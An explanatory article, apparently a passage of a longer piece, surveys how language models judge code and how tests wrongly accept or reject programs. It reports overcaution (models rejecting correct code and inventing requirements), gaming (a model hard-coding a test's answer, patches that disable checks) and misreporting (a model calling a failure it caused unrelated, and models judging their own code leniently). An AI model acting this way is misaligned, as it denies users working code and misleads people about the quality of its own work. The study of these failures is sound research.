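# Checking a model's verdict on code by running generated tests, and how wrong code still passes

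## Tests, specifications and the two ways a check can be wrong

Language models can review code as well as write it. Given a program and a description of what it must do, a model can judge whether the program meets the description and, if it doesn't, write a corrected version. The yes-or-no judgment is the model's verdict. Verdicts are often wrong. Models approve faulty code, and they also reject and rewrite code that works. Researchers have therefore looked for a firmer way to check a verdict than rereading the code, and the obvious candidate is to run the code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) proposed running both the original program and the model's fix on a benchmark's tests plus some newly generated ones, and using the results to check the verdict.

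How reliable test results are depends on the tests, because a wrong program can pass many of them and a correct program can fail one.

### Specifications, test cases and oracles

A specification is a statement of what a program must do. Engineers sometimes write one in logic, precisely enough that a computer can prove a program meets it on every input. Most code has only a sentence or two of prose, perhaps with a couple of examples, and whoever checks the code has to work from that.

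A test case is an input together with a rule for deciding whether the program's output is right, and a test suite is a collection of test cases. In Python, a test case is usually written as a one-line assertion, such as `assert f([1, 1, 2]) == 1`, which raises an error if the function `f` returns anything but 1. Whatever decides that 1 is the right answer is called the oracle, and it can be wrong whether it is a person who worked the answer out by hand, a trusted program, or a majority vote among several programs.

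Running code has a large advantage over comparing its text with a reference answer, because two correct programs may look nothing alike. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* for counting a program as correct if it passes a set of tests. This practice has since become standard for measuring how well models write code.

A program is correct if its output is right on every legal input, meaning every input that the specification allows. A test suite samples only some of those inputs, usually a handful out of an unlimited number. Passing is therefore not sufficient for correctness, because the program may go wrong on an input that nobody sampled. It is necessary only if each test uses a legal input and accepts every output that the specification permits, in which case a single failure shows that the program is incorrect. Many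 real tests do not meet these conditions, so a correct program can fail them.

### A wrong program that passes

Take this requirement: return how many distinct values occur more than once in a list. For [1, 1, 2] the answer is 1, since only the value 1 repeats. A programmer in a hurry might write:

```python
def count_repeated(items):
    return len(items) - len(set(items))
```

Python's `set` keeps one copy of each value, so the function returns the length of the list minus its number of distinct values. It correctly returns 3 − 2 = 1 on [1, 1, 2], 0 on the empty list and on [1, 2, 3], and 2 on [1, 1, 2, 2]. On [1, 1, 1] it returns 3 − 1 = 2, but the right answer is 1.

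The function counts surplus copies. A value that occurs *c* times adds *c* − 1 to the result, but it should add exactly 1 whenever *c* is 2 or more. The two counts agree when a value occurs once or twice, so the program is wrong on exactly the lists in which some value occurs at least three times.

The number of tests is therefore a poor guide to whether they will catch a bug. Suppose a tester generates lists of five numbers, each drawn at random from 1 to 1,000. The chance that such a list contains the same number three times is about 1 in 100,000, so a thousand of these lists would catch the bug about 1% of the time, while the single list [1, 1, 1] would always catch it.

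### False acceptance and false rejection

The wrong program above passes a suite made up of [1, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3], which is a false acceptance. The opposite error, a false rejection, is just as easy to produce. Suppose the tester adds a case that requires the function to raise an error on an empty list. The requirement doesn't mention errors, and no value in an empty list occurs more than once, so a correct program can return 0 and fail the test.

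| | The check passes the program | The check fails the program |
|---|---|---|
| The program meets its specification | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| The program does not meet its specification | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The table applies to a model's verdict as well as to a test suite, with "yes" for a pass and "no" for a fail.

Papers label the two errors differently, so their published figures need to be compared with care. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive case, so a "false positive" is buggy code that a model accepts, and a "false negative" is correct code that it rejects. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, use "false-positives" for something close to the reverse. They run a model's program and a trusted one on the same inputs and look for differences. If the task does not allow an input, the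 two programs can differ on it although neither is at fault, and they call this false alarm a false positive. A reader who applies one paper's definition to the other's false-positive rate will get the errors backwards. Using the terms "acceptance" and "rejection" avoids this confusion.

The two errors also differ in how easy they are to demonstrate. One wrong program that passes is enough to show that a suite accepts wrong code. Showing that a suite rejects correct code is harder, as Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, because a program that fails may simply be wrong, and finding out means judging it against an informally worded specification. They add that loosening a strict test to admit other correct programs can also let wrong ones through.

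### Plausible patches and correct patches

Researchers in automated program repair ran into false acceptance on a large scale before language models wrote much code. A repair tool takes a buggy program and a test suite that the program partly fails, generates many candidate changes, called patches, and keeps any patch that makes the whole suite pass. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, built its patches by deleting pieces of the program and copying in pieces from elsewhere in it. It reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs.

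Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches produced the right outputs even on the inputs in the test suite. The fault was in the oracle, since some test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code and ignored what it printed. The other 18 defects had what Qi and colleagues called a plausible patch, one that gives correct outputs on every input in the suite. Only 2 of the 105 defects had a correct patch.

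Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were equivalent to a single change that deletes functionality. If a piece of code misbehaves in one test and no other test needs that code, deleting it makes the whole suite pass. They also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, slightly better than GenProg on both counts.

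The same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the gap differently, by holding some tests back. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small programs from students' homework, each program with two independently built test suites. They gave the repair tool one suite and judged its patches on the other. The median GenProg patch passed 100% of the tests it was built to pass, by definition, and 75.0% of the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues called this overfitting, a term from machine learning for a result that fits the examples used to produce it and fails on new ones. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own bugs. Because the programs were tiny and written by beginners, the 75% is weak evidence about industrial code.

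The duplicate counter shows how a patch can overfit by fixing the behavior the suite tests while breaking some it doesn't. Suppose the suite has two cases, [1, 1, 2] and [1, 1, 1], both with expected answer 1. The program fails on [1, 1, 1]. A patch that returns 1 whenever the old formula gives more than 1 passes both cases, so it is plausible. But on [1, 1, 2, 2] the patched program returns 1, where the unpatched one correctly returned 2.

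Repair tools produced patches like that partly because of the candidates they searched through. Long and Rinard, in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), examined the sets of candidate patches that two later tools search. For each defect, a set typically held at most one correct patch and orders of magnitude more wrong patches that passed every test. A language model does not pick its fixes from such a set, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio, but its patches can also be plausible without being correct.

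### Four benchmarks

Much of the evidence on checking code with tests comes from four benchmarks, that is, fixed collections of programming tasks that come with tests.

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released in 2021, has 164 hand-written problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do. One problem asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. Liu and colleagues show a ChatGPT solution that sorts the elements correctly but then, in its last step, converts them to a set, which does not preserve order. The solution passes the original tests because the elements happen to come out in order on those inputs, but it fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

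MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, contains 974 short Python tasks, each usually described in one sentence and checked by three assertions. Austin, Odena and colleagues introduced it in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). One task is to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every solution their model produced deleted all occurrences, and every one passed, because no test string contained the character more than twice. The researchers then wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of these by the original tests but only 29 by the harder ones, so they estimated that about 12% of apparent solutions would fail harder tests. The model could also see the assertions while it wrote the code. When it was asked to recognize Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, it once wrote a program that returns true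 for 383 and false for everything else; 383 was the only Woodall number in the tests.

In *QuixBugs* (2017), Lin, Koppel and colleagues assembled 40 classic algorithms in Python and Java, each with a bug on a single line and a set of tests, some of which the buggy version passes and some of which it fails. The programs come from a contest that gave people one minute to find the fix. QuixBugs includes a broken and a corrected version of each program, so it suits the study of verdicts, where both kinds of error matter. Jin and Chen also paired HumanEval and MBPP problems with buggy versions, which gave them more than 700 tasks across the three benchmarks.

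SWE-bench moves from single functions to whole projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, drew 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model receives an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a feature, along with the project's code, and must produce a patch. The developers' own patch serves as the reference solution. Two groups of tests, which the model does not see, decide the result:

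- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the unpatched code and must pass afterwards. They check that the patch resolves the issue, and every task has at least one.
- Pass-to-pass tests succeed on the unpatched code and must go on succeeding. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.

A patch counts as a solution only if it passes both groups. In the duplicate counter, [1, 1, 1] would be a fail-to-pass test and [1, 1, 2] a pass-to-pass test, and the capping patch would pass both. Adding [1, 1, 2, 2] to the pass-to-pass group would make it fail. In SWE-bench, the median task has 51 tests that check existing behavior, which is far better protection than one test but still incomplete.

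*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example that could have come from the GenProg era. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, creating a point with integer coordinates under a certain setting crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates. An AI tool's patch switched off the check for imaginary coordinates whenever that setting applied. The crash disappeared and the tests passed, but the patch also let through points with imaginary coordinates, which the developers' patch still rejected.

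SWE-bench also rejects correct work. Developers wrote most of its tests to confirm one particular fix, so a test can depend on details that aren't in the issue. Aggarwal and Hu describe an issue in the web framework Django, where a date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test passes only if the code returns the exact string "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, fixes the crash but fails the test. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tasks by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and it kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Some tests that reject correct solutions remained, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives them as one of two reasons for dropping the benchmark. The other is that models had seen some of the answers in training.

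OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that some of the tests are too strict and others check so little that incomplete fixes can pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in the same report.

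## How models misjudge code they only read

Tests that are too strict or too loose would matter less if a language model could determine whether a program is right by reading it. Jin and Chen measured how well five models do this by giving each one a requirement and a Python function and asking whether the function meets the requirement. The models had to answer yes or no without running any code.

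Every task came with a correct and a buggy program, so the results showed models both rejecting correct code and accepting buggy code. The buggy HumanEval functions come from a published collection whose makers put a bug into each correct solution. For MBPP, Jin and Chen took the faulty opening of each function from another collection and added the rest of the correct solution.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two smaller models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1. All five were released in 2024 or 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

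### What happens when the prompt asks for more

Jin and Chen put the question in three ways. In the first prompt, they asked only for the verdict. In the second, they asked for the verdict and then a short explanation. In the third, the full prompt, they asked for the verdict and then, if the answer was no, an explanation of the mismatch and a corrected program.

The table gives the results on HumanEval. The first figure in each cell is the share of buggy programs the model accepted, and the second is the share of correct programs it rejected.

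| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% / 26% | 0% / 59% | 0% / 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% / 26% | 7% / 23% | 5% / 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% / 26% | 1% / 34% | 1% / 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% / 57% | 7% / 87% | 6% / 84% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 7% / 36% | 15% / 31% | 5% / 49% |

With the simplest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. With the full prompt, all five models rejected more correct programs on all three benchmarks, but they usually accepted fewer incorrect ones.

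GPT-4o had the most lopsided trade-off between wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. On MBPP it rejected 184 correct programs (35.9%) when asked only for a verdict and 451 (87.9%) under the full prompt. Most of the increase came from asking for an explanation, which alone raised the rate to 74.1%. The full prompt added 267 wrong rejections while reducing wrong acceptances from 19 to almost none. Half the programs in this collection are buggy, and where most code is correct, the full prompt would add even more wrong rejections for each wrong acceptance it avoided.

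The explanation prompt affected the models differently. It made Mistral more lenient on both HumanEval and MBPP. On HumanEval, Mistral's false acceptances doubled and its false rejections fell slightly, while Gemini made slightly fewer errors of both kinds. On QuixBugs, switching from the bare question to the full prompt raised Llama's false acceptance rate from 27.5% to 30.0% and its false rejection rate from 52.5% to 77.5%. QuixBugs is small, though, so a single program changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points.

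Jin and Chen suggest that the fuller prompts bring out deeper auditing, which makes the models more conservative. This is doubtful because all three prompts ask for the verdict first. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot have informed it. The request for an explanation could still have changed the verdict. In the full prompt, both later steps apply only if the answer is no, so a model that answers yes has nothing more to write, and this may be enough to bias its answer.

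In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), models that reason at length before giving a verdict consistently judged code better than models that don't. The models that don't reason at length scored below 60%, where guessing would have scored 50%.

The rates are also less steady than they look. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the full prompt, as a baseline for their filter, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 46% of the correct HumanEval programs, compared with 36% in the first set. A gap of a few points between two models or two prompts therefore means little. GPT-4o's jump on MBPP is far too large to dismiss this way, and its rejection rate there is almost the same in the second set.

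### The first report of over-correction

Jin and Chen had already described this pattern in August 2025, in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*. They called it over-correction, a model's tendency to find faults in correct code and rewrite it. In their tests, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, 22.0% when it had to explain and 11.0% when it also had to offer a fix. In the 2026 study, the same model accepted about 74% of them with the verdict-only prompt. The effect went in the same direction in both studies, but the verdict-only acceptance rates differed by more than 20 percentage points.

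Jin and Chen's first study also tried two prompts meant to reduce over-correction. One told the model to list everything the code must do to meet the requirement, check the code against each item, and only then decide. The other told it to describe what the program should do and, separately, what the code does, then compare the two. On HumanEval, the first prompt raised GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs from 52.4% to 72.0%, and the second raised it to 85.4%. On MBPP, the first prompt lowered acceptance from 63.7% to 48.3%.

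Those gains are hard to interpret because the 2025 study used only correct programs, so a prompt that made the model label every program correct would have scored 100%. The 2026 study avoided this problem by pairing each program with a buggy version.

### The reasons models gave

The 2026 study collected 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code and sorted them by the main complaint. Four complaints made up 87% of the total. They are easiest to see on a correct version of the duplicate counter, which must return how many distinct values occur more than once:

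```python
def count_repeated(items):
    return sum(1 for v in set(items) if items.count(v) > 1)
```

A model that over-corrects might object to it in any of these ways (the shares are Jin and Chen's, the objections are made up for illustration):

- Logic error, 48.2%: the function "does not count repeats properly". The model often gives no input on which it would fail.
- Added requirement, 14.1%: the function should raise an error on an empty list, although nobody asked for that.
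- Boundary error, 13.2%: the comparison should be `>= 1` instead of `> 1`.
- Misread specification, 11.7%: [1, 1, 1] should give 2, because the model thinks the task is to count surplus copies.

The same four complaints led the list for every model. Objections to style or speed were rare, even though those would at least sometimes be true. (The function above is slow on long lists.)

Running the code can settle some of these complaints more easily than others. If a model reports a logic error, someone can check by running the program on a few lists. An invented requirement is harder to check, because the model may also write it into a test.

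Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. An MBPP description can have several sensible readings, and the correct solution follows only one of them. *MHPP* (2024) traced 18.8% of the errors it examined on MBPP to unclear descriptions, missing constraints or wrong test cases in the tasks themselves. Jin and Chen acknowledge the problem. It could help explain why most of the models rejected far more correct code on MBPP than on HumanEval, but vague wording alone cannot explain why GPT-4o rejected 184 programs under one prompt and 451 under another, since the requirements were the same.

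The models' explanations did not always support their verdicts. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare each explanation with its verdict, without judging the code itself. GPT-4o's own answers contained 61 contradictions, and in 93% of them it had rejected a program while describing it as fine. Gemini's contained 147, and in 88% of them it had accepted a program while pointing out a defect, which someone who reads only the verdict would miss.

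Even when a model rightly rejected a buggy program, its explanation matched the recorded cause in only 38% to 75% of cases, compared with 91% to 100% for the recorded symptom, depending on the model and benchmark. Part of that gap comes from the labels. The symptoms are broad categories such as wrong output or a crash, so "it returns the wrong output" is a safe guess about most bugs. A correct explanation can also fail to match the cause label. One buggy function was supposed to count the digits of a number, but its loop stopped when the number reached 12. The model quoted the faulty condition and correctly explained that the loop should run until the number reaches 0. This still counted as a mismatch because the model called the fault "missing logic" and the label was "value misuse".

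### Reviewing the work of coding agents

Short functions with planted bugs differ greatly from the code that models now write. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested reviewers on changes to real Python projects. The changes came from a larger experiment in which ten coding agents worked through chains of requests and hidden tests graded each result.

Cuadron and Gupta picked 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten agents. An implementation counted as wrong if it failed the hidden tests for its own request or broke behavior that earlier tests had confirmed. They paired each one with a correct implementation from another attempt by the same agent at the same request. The same ten models served as reviewers. Each judged all 2,180 implementations, one at a time, and could accept, reject or abstain. The researchers removed identifying details from the project's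 history to hide which agent had written the code.

These reviewers could write and run their own tests as well as read the code. Each worked in a fresh copy of the project, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time. They were still right only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The table's last column shows how often a reviewer rejected the incorrect code in a pair and accepted the correct code. GLM models come from Zhipu AI and Kimi from Moonshot AI, both Chinese companies.

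| Reviewer | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
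| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven reviewers accepted nearly all the implementations, and the three GPT models rejected about half. GPT-6 Astra accepted the smallest share of wrong implementations, 40%, but it also accepted only about 42% of the correct ones, so its verdict was almost unrelated to whether the code worked. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it was right on only about 58% of the items.

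Astra correctly told the working version from the broken one in 8.6% of pairs. Its other rates imply that in about 7% it got them backwards, accepting the broken version and rejecting the working one. It gave both versions the same verdict in the other five-sixths or so. Its verdicts seem to have depended much more on the request, or on the general look of the solution, than on whether the code worked. For Opus 5.5, the same calculation gives 19% right and about 4% backwards.

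Being able to run code helped so little because the reviewers' tests rarely exposed the defect. The tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews. But in only 12.8% of pairs did the wrong version fail Opus 5.5's tests while the correct version passed them, and the other reviewers' rates were between 2% and 8%.

The GPT models judged their own code more leniently than other models' code, although they weren't told which was theirs. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected far fewer of their own correct implementations than of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'. A developer who asks a model to review code it wrote should expect a more lenient and less useful verdict.

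Some of the "wrong" implementations may have been acceptable, but mislabeling can't account for a result this poor. Cuadron and Gupta had models investigate all 4,787 failed requests in the main experiment, and the models attributed 795, or about 17%, to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. If the same share of the review items were mislabeled and Opus 5.5 accepted all of those, it would still have accepted about 72% of the truly wrong implementations.

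### Why the errors point in different directions

Jin and Chen's models mostly erred by rejecting correct code, while most of Cuadron and Gupta's erred by accepting wrong code. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to any single cause, but some of the differences clearly matter.

One difference is where the wrong programs came from. Somebody had planted the bugs in the HumanEval functions, and a careful reader can often spot a changed operator in ten lines of code. The wrong implementations in the agent study came from a capable agent that had submitted them as finished, generally after they passed its own tests. The agent had probably already fixed any mistake it could easily spot, so reviewers with similar abilities had to find the ones it had missed.

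The size of the task also affects which mistakes a reviewer is likely to make. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, the median request has a 493-word specification, and the developers' own solution changes 73 lines across three files. A reviewer can miss that the code fails one requirement in such a specification, or that it breaks a part of the project the reviewer never opened. A one-sentence MBPP task contains little to overlook, but a reviewer can easily imagine requirements that aren't there.

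Changing only the model can reverse the direction of the errors. Opus 5.5 and Astra reviewed the same implementations under the same conditions and erred in opposite directions. Even a single model may not have a fixed tendency. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), GPT-4 recognized only 46% of correct Python functions and misjudged 35% of wrong ones, but on Java it misjudged wrong code more often than correct code.

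The material shown with a patch can also shift a reviewer from accepting most patches to rejecting most of them. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave the same reviewer the same patches and changed only the accompanying material. Given just the patch, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of defective patches and rejected almost no good ones. Given an organized summary that included an unverified list of possibly missing work, it caught 91% but also rejected 86% of the good patches. The comparison used only 32 patches, so the exact rates are rough, but the shift is too large to be chance. It resembles what happened to GPT-4o when the prompt directed its attention to faults.

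A model reviewer may also notice a defect and still accept the code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches to Django that had all passed the SWE-bench tests. Stricter tests and a recheck of every label showed that 55 of the patches were wrong. The reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and its effort setting. In 111 of the 290 wrong acceptances, the reviewer described the defect that the stricter test checks for but passed the patch anyway. The reviewers had been told to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. A model that examined the wrong patches afterwards judged that, for 32 of the 55, the issue does not require the behavior that the stricter test checks for. Many of the wrong acceptances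 therefore look more like disagreements about the specification than failures to see the bug.

More effort before the verdict helped in that study, and for one model, Opus 5.5, it helped without the trade-off that Jin and Chen saw. Opus 5.5 wrongly accepted 37 of 55 incorrect patches at low effort and 25 at high effort, and it rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at both settings.

The two main studies have no models or programs in common, so comparing them can't show that models have gone from too strict to too lenient, or that newer models are worse at finding bugs. To find out why the results differ, someone would have to give the same reviewers both sets of programs under the same prompt. The 53% is also not an estimate of accuracy on everyday code, because every pair involved a request that the agent had got wrong at least once, and exactly half of the items were wrong.

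With a more ordinary mix of correct and wrong patches, a model's verdict helps modestly. Shen and colleagues calculated that if one patch in six is wrong, 83% of patches are correct when all are accepted, compared with 91% when only those approved by Opus 5.5 at high effort are accepted.

Whether a check can correct a wrong verdict also depends on whether the model wrongly rejected or wrongly accepted the program. Jin and Chen's filter runs only when a model has rejected a program and supplied a fix. It can overturn some of GPT-4o's rejections of correct MBPP programs, but it doesn't check wrong programs that the model accepts.

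## Running the original code against the model's proposed fix

In 2025, Jin and Chen tried to reduce over-correction with prompts that no longer asked for a fix. Their 2026 method, the Fix-guided Verification Filter, still asks for a fix and uses it to check the model's verdict. When the model rejects a program and writes a corrected version, both programs are run on the same inputs, and the results can support or undermine the rejection.

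### How the filter decides

The filter starts only when a model answers no and supplies a fix. It has four steps:

1. Extract the fixed program from the model's reply.
2. Have GPT-4o write extra test cases from the task's description and examples. GPT-4o does this whichever model gave the verdict.
3. Run the original program and the fix on the benchmark's own tests and on the extra ones.
4. Keep or reverse the no, depending on which programs pass.

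| | The fix passes | The fix fails |
|---|---|---|
| The original passes | The fix was unnecessary: change the verdict to yes, provided both programs give the same outputs on the extra inputs | The fix did damage: change the verdict to yes |
| The original fails | The repair worked: keep the no | Unclear: set the extra tests aside and judge again |

When both programs fail, the extra tests may require something that the description doesn't, or the original may be wrong and the repair unsuccessful. Failed repairs used to be common. In *OctoPack*, the source of the buggy HumanEval functions, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could repair only 47% of the Python ones. The filter handles both possibilities by falling back on the benchmark's tests and asking the model for a new judgment, showing it the tests that failed. If two such rounds don't resolve the question, the filter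 keeps the model's original "no". Jin and Chen give no reason for stopping at two. According to *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), researchers often set small limits like this without evidence for the number.

The fix affects the verdict less than the filter's name suggests. If the original passes, the verdict becomes yes whether the fix passes or fails, unless both programs pass but give different outputs. That exception can't occur if every test accepts only one exact output. If the original fails, the fix helps to separate a real bug from a bad test, since a test that neither program passes may itself be wrong. Much of the filter's benefit might therefore come from running the original program alone, but Jin and Chen report no comparison with that simpler check.

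### The duplicate counter under the filter

The wrong duplicate counter returns the length of a list minus the number of distinct values in it, so it overcounts any value that occurs three or more times. Suppose a model rejects it and supplies a correct version, and the tests are the first four inputs below.

| Input | Right answer | Original | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 2] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [1, 2, 3] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
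| [] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [1, 1, 2, 2] | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [1, 1, 1] | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The original code and the proposed fix produce the same outputs and pass all four tests. The filter therefore treats the fix as unnecessary and changes the model's correct "no" to a "yes", accepting wrong code. With the fifth input added, the original fails and the fix passes, so the filter keeps the "no".

The fifth test helps only if its expected output is right. If GPT-4o had written 2, the wrong program would pass and the correct fix would fail. The filter would then treat the fix as wrong. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) uses the term "misguided" for tests that pass on buggy code and fail on the fixed version, and examines how buggy code leads models to write them. Jin and Chen lower this risk by having GPT-4o work from the description.

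Now suppose the original is the correct counter, and the model wrongly proposes changing `> 1` to `>= 1`. The proposed fix counts every distinct value and returns 2 on [1, 1, 2]. The original passes and the fix fails, so the verdict correctly becomes yes.

A subtler bad fix would lead to the same result. If the model replaced the correct counter with the surplus-copies formula, the first four tests would miss the error, so both programs would pass and the verdict would still become yes. Gaps in the tests therefore matter only when the original is wrong, because they let it pass.

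The filter can keep a wrong verdict when the fix and the test share an invented requirement. Suppose the model's fix raises an error on an empty list, though the task doesn't require it, and GPT-4o writes a test that expects the error. The original code fails the test and the fix passes, so the filter counts the fix as a successful repair.

### Needless fixes that do damage

Models sometimes break working code while trying to fix it. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models repeatedly look for bugs in the same C++ programs, with no tests and no memory of earlier rounds. In one setup, the programs started out correct and the models made one edit at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke the program in 29% of the rounds that started with working code and repaired it in only 6% of the rounds that started with broken code. For Qwen2.5-7B, the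 figures were 42% and 4%. The breakage rate fell to 17% for Gemini and 10% for Qwen when the models rewrote the whole program instead.

Stronger models can also break correct code. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes a case in which Claude Opus had correctly fixed how the web browser qutebrowser reads color values. An AI reviewer asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet added them, but it also rewrote the rounding arithmetic, which broke an existing test. Sonnet noted the failure but labeled it unrelated to its changes. Running the earlier version on the same test would have shown that the rewrite caused the failure.

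Edits rarely broke passing code in Imbue's small controlled trial, which covered 15 tasks whose solutions already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues in 8, and the follow-up edits broke 1. Imbue also found that telling Sonnet to skip any issue it wasn't confident about eliminated the worst breakages, which suggests that rewording the request for a fix could prevent some of the damage the filter looks for.

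### What the filter changed

Jin and Chen compared the five models' verdicts under the full prompt with and without the filter. The share of correct programs that each model rejected fell on every benchmark:

| Correct programs rejected | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% → 23.2% | 88.7% → 40.0% | 57.5% → 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% → 5.8% | 30.1% → 10.2% | 20.0% → 12.5% |
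| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% → 8.7% | 61.2% → 27.2% | 50.0% → 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% → 27.4% | 90.8% → 23.6% | 70.0% → 25.0% |
| Mistral Small | 50.0% → 16.5% | 74.1% → 43.5% | 57.5% → 32.5% |
| Mean | 54.8% → 16.3% | 69.0% → 28.9% | 51.0% → 24.0% |

The share of buggy programs that they accepted mostly rose a little:

| Buggy programs accepted | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
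| GPT-4o | 0.0% → 1.8% | 0.0% → 0.4% | 5.0% → 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.8% → 6.4% | 11.1% → 10.2% | 22.5% → 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% → 3.1% | 5.3% → 5.6% | 5.0% → 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% → 6.1% | 1.5% → 1.7% | 17.5% → 20.0% |
| Mistral Small | 3.7% → 5.5% | 4.3% → 4.7% | 22.5% → 25.0% |

HumanEval has 164 tasks, so for GPT-4o the filter reversed the wrong rejection of about 78 correct programs and let through 3 more buggy ones. On MBPP, it reversed about 260 wrong rejections and let through 2 more buggy programs. On QuixBugs, where one program is 2.5 percentage points, four of the models accepted one more buggy program with the filter than without it. The number of wrong rejections reversed ranged from 3 for Gemini to 18 for Llama.

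The filter made GPT-4o's rejections much more reliable and its acceptances slightly less so. Without the filter, GPT-4o accepted 48 HumanEval programs, all of them correct, and rejected 280, of which only 164 (59%) were buggy. With the filter, 126 of its 129 acceptances (98%) and 161 of its 199 rejections (81%) were right. These percentages depend on the benchmark's even split between correct and buggy programs. Where most code is wrong, an acceptance would be less reliable.

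### Why the filter cannot catch wrong acceptances

The filter runs only after the model rejects a program, so it can reduce false rejections but cannot reduce false acceptances, and it may add to them. Gemini accepted 9 of the 40 buggy QuixBugs programs, and the filter was never run on those nine. It would do little for reviewers that mostly err by accepting wrong code, as most of those in Cuadron and Gupta's study did.

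Yet Gemini's false acceptance rate fell on both HumanEval and MBPP. The filter's rules can't lower that rate if the figures with and without the filter describe the same set of answers. The filtered figure may come from fresh answers, because Jin and Chen ran the filter as part of the judging process instead of applying it to saved verdicts. Some programs also seem to be missing from the counts. Gemini's HumanEval rates of 7.8% and 6.4% would be 12.8 and 10.5 programs out of 164, so neither can be a share of the full set.

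The unfiltered rates also differ between Jin and Chen's two sets of results, sometimes by more than the filter changed them. Llama accepted 30.0% of the buggy QuixBugs programs in one set and 17.5% in the other, a difference of five programs, while the filter supposedly added only one false acceptance. The small increases in false acceptance are therefore too uncertain to compare between models. Gemini's improvement on QuixBugs is also doubtful, because the filter supposedly kept three correct programs from being rejected, but the two unfiltered figures differ by five programs.

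Most of the reductions in false rejection, such as GPT-4o's 49 points on MBPP, are too large to explain this way.

### Tests that already contain the answers

The filter had a trusted test suite for every task, which many code reviewers lack. Muennighoff and colleagues wrote each HumanEval bug so that the program still ran but failed at least one unit test, and the correct solutions pass all the tests. Anyone could therefore sort all 328 programs correctly by running HumanEval's tests, without using the model's verdict.

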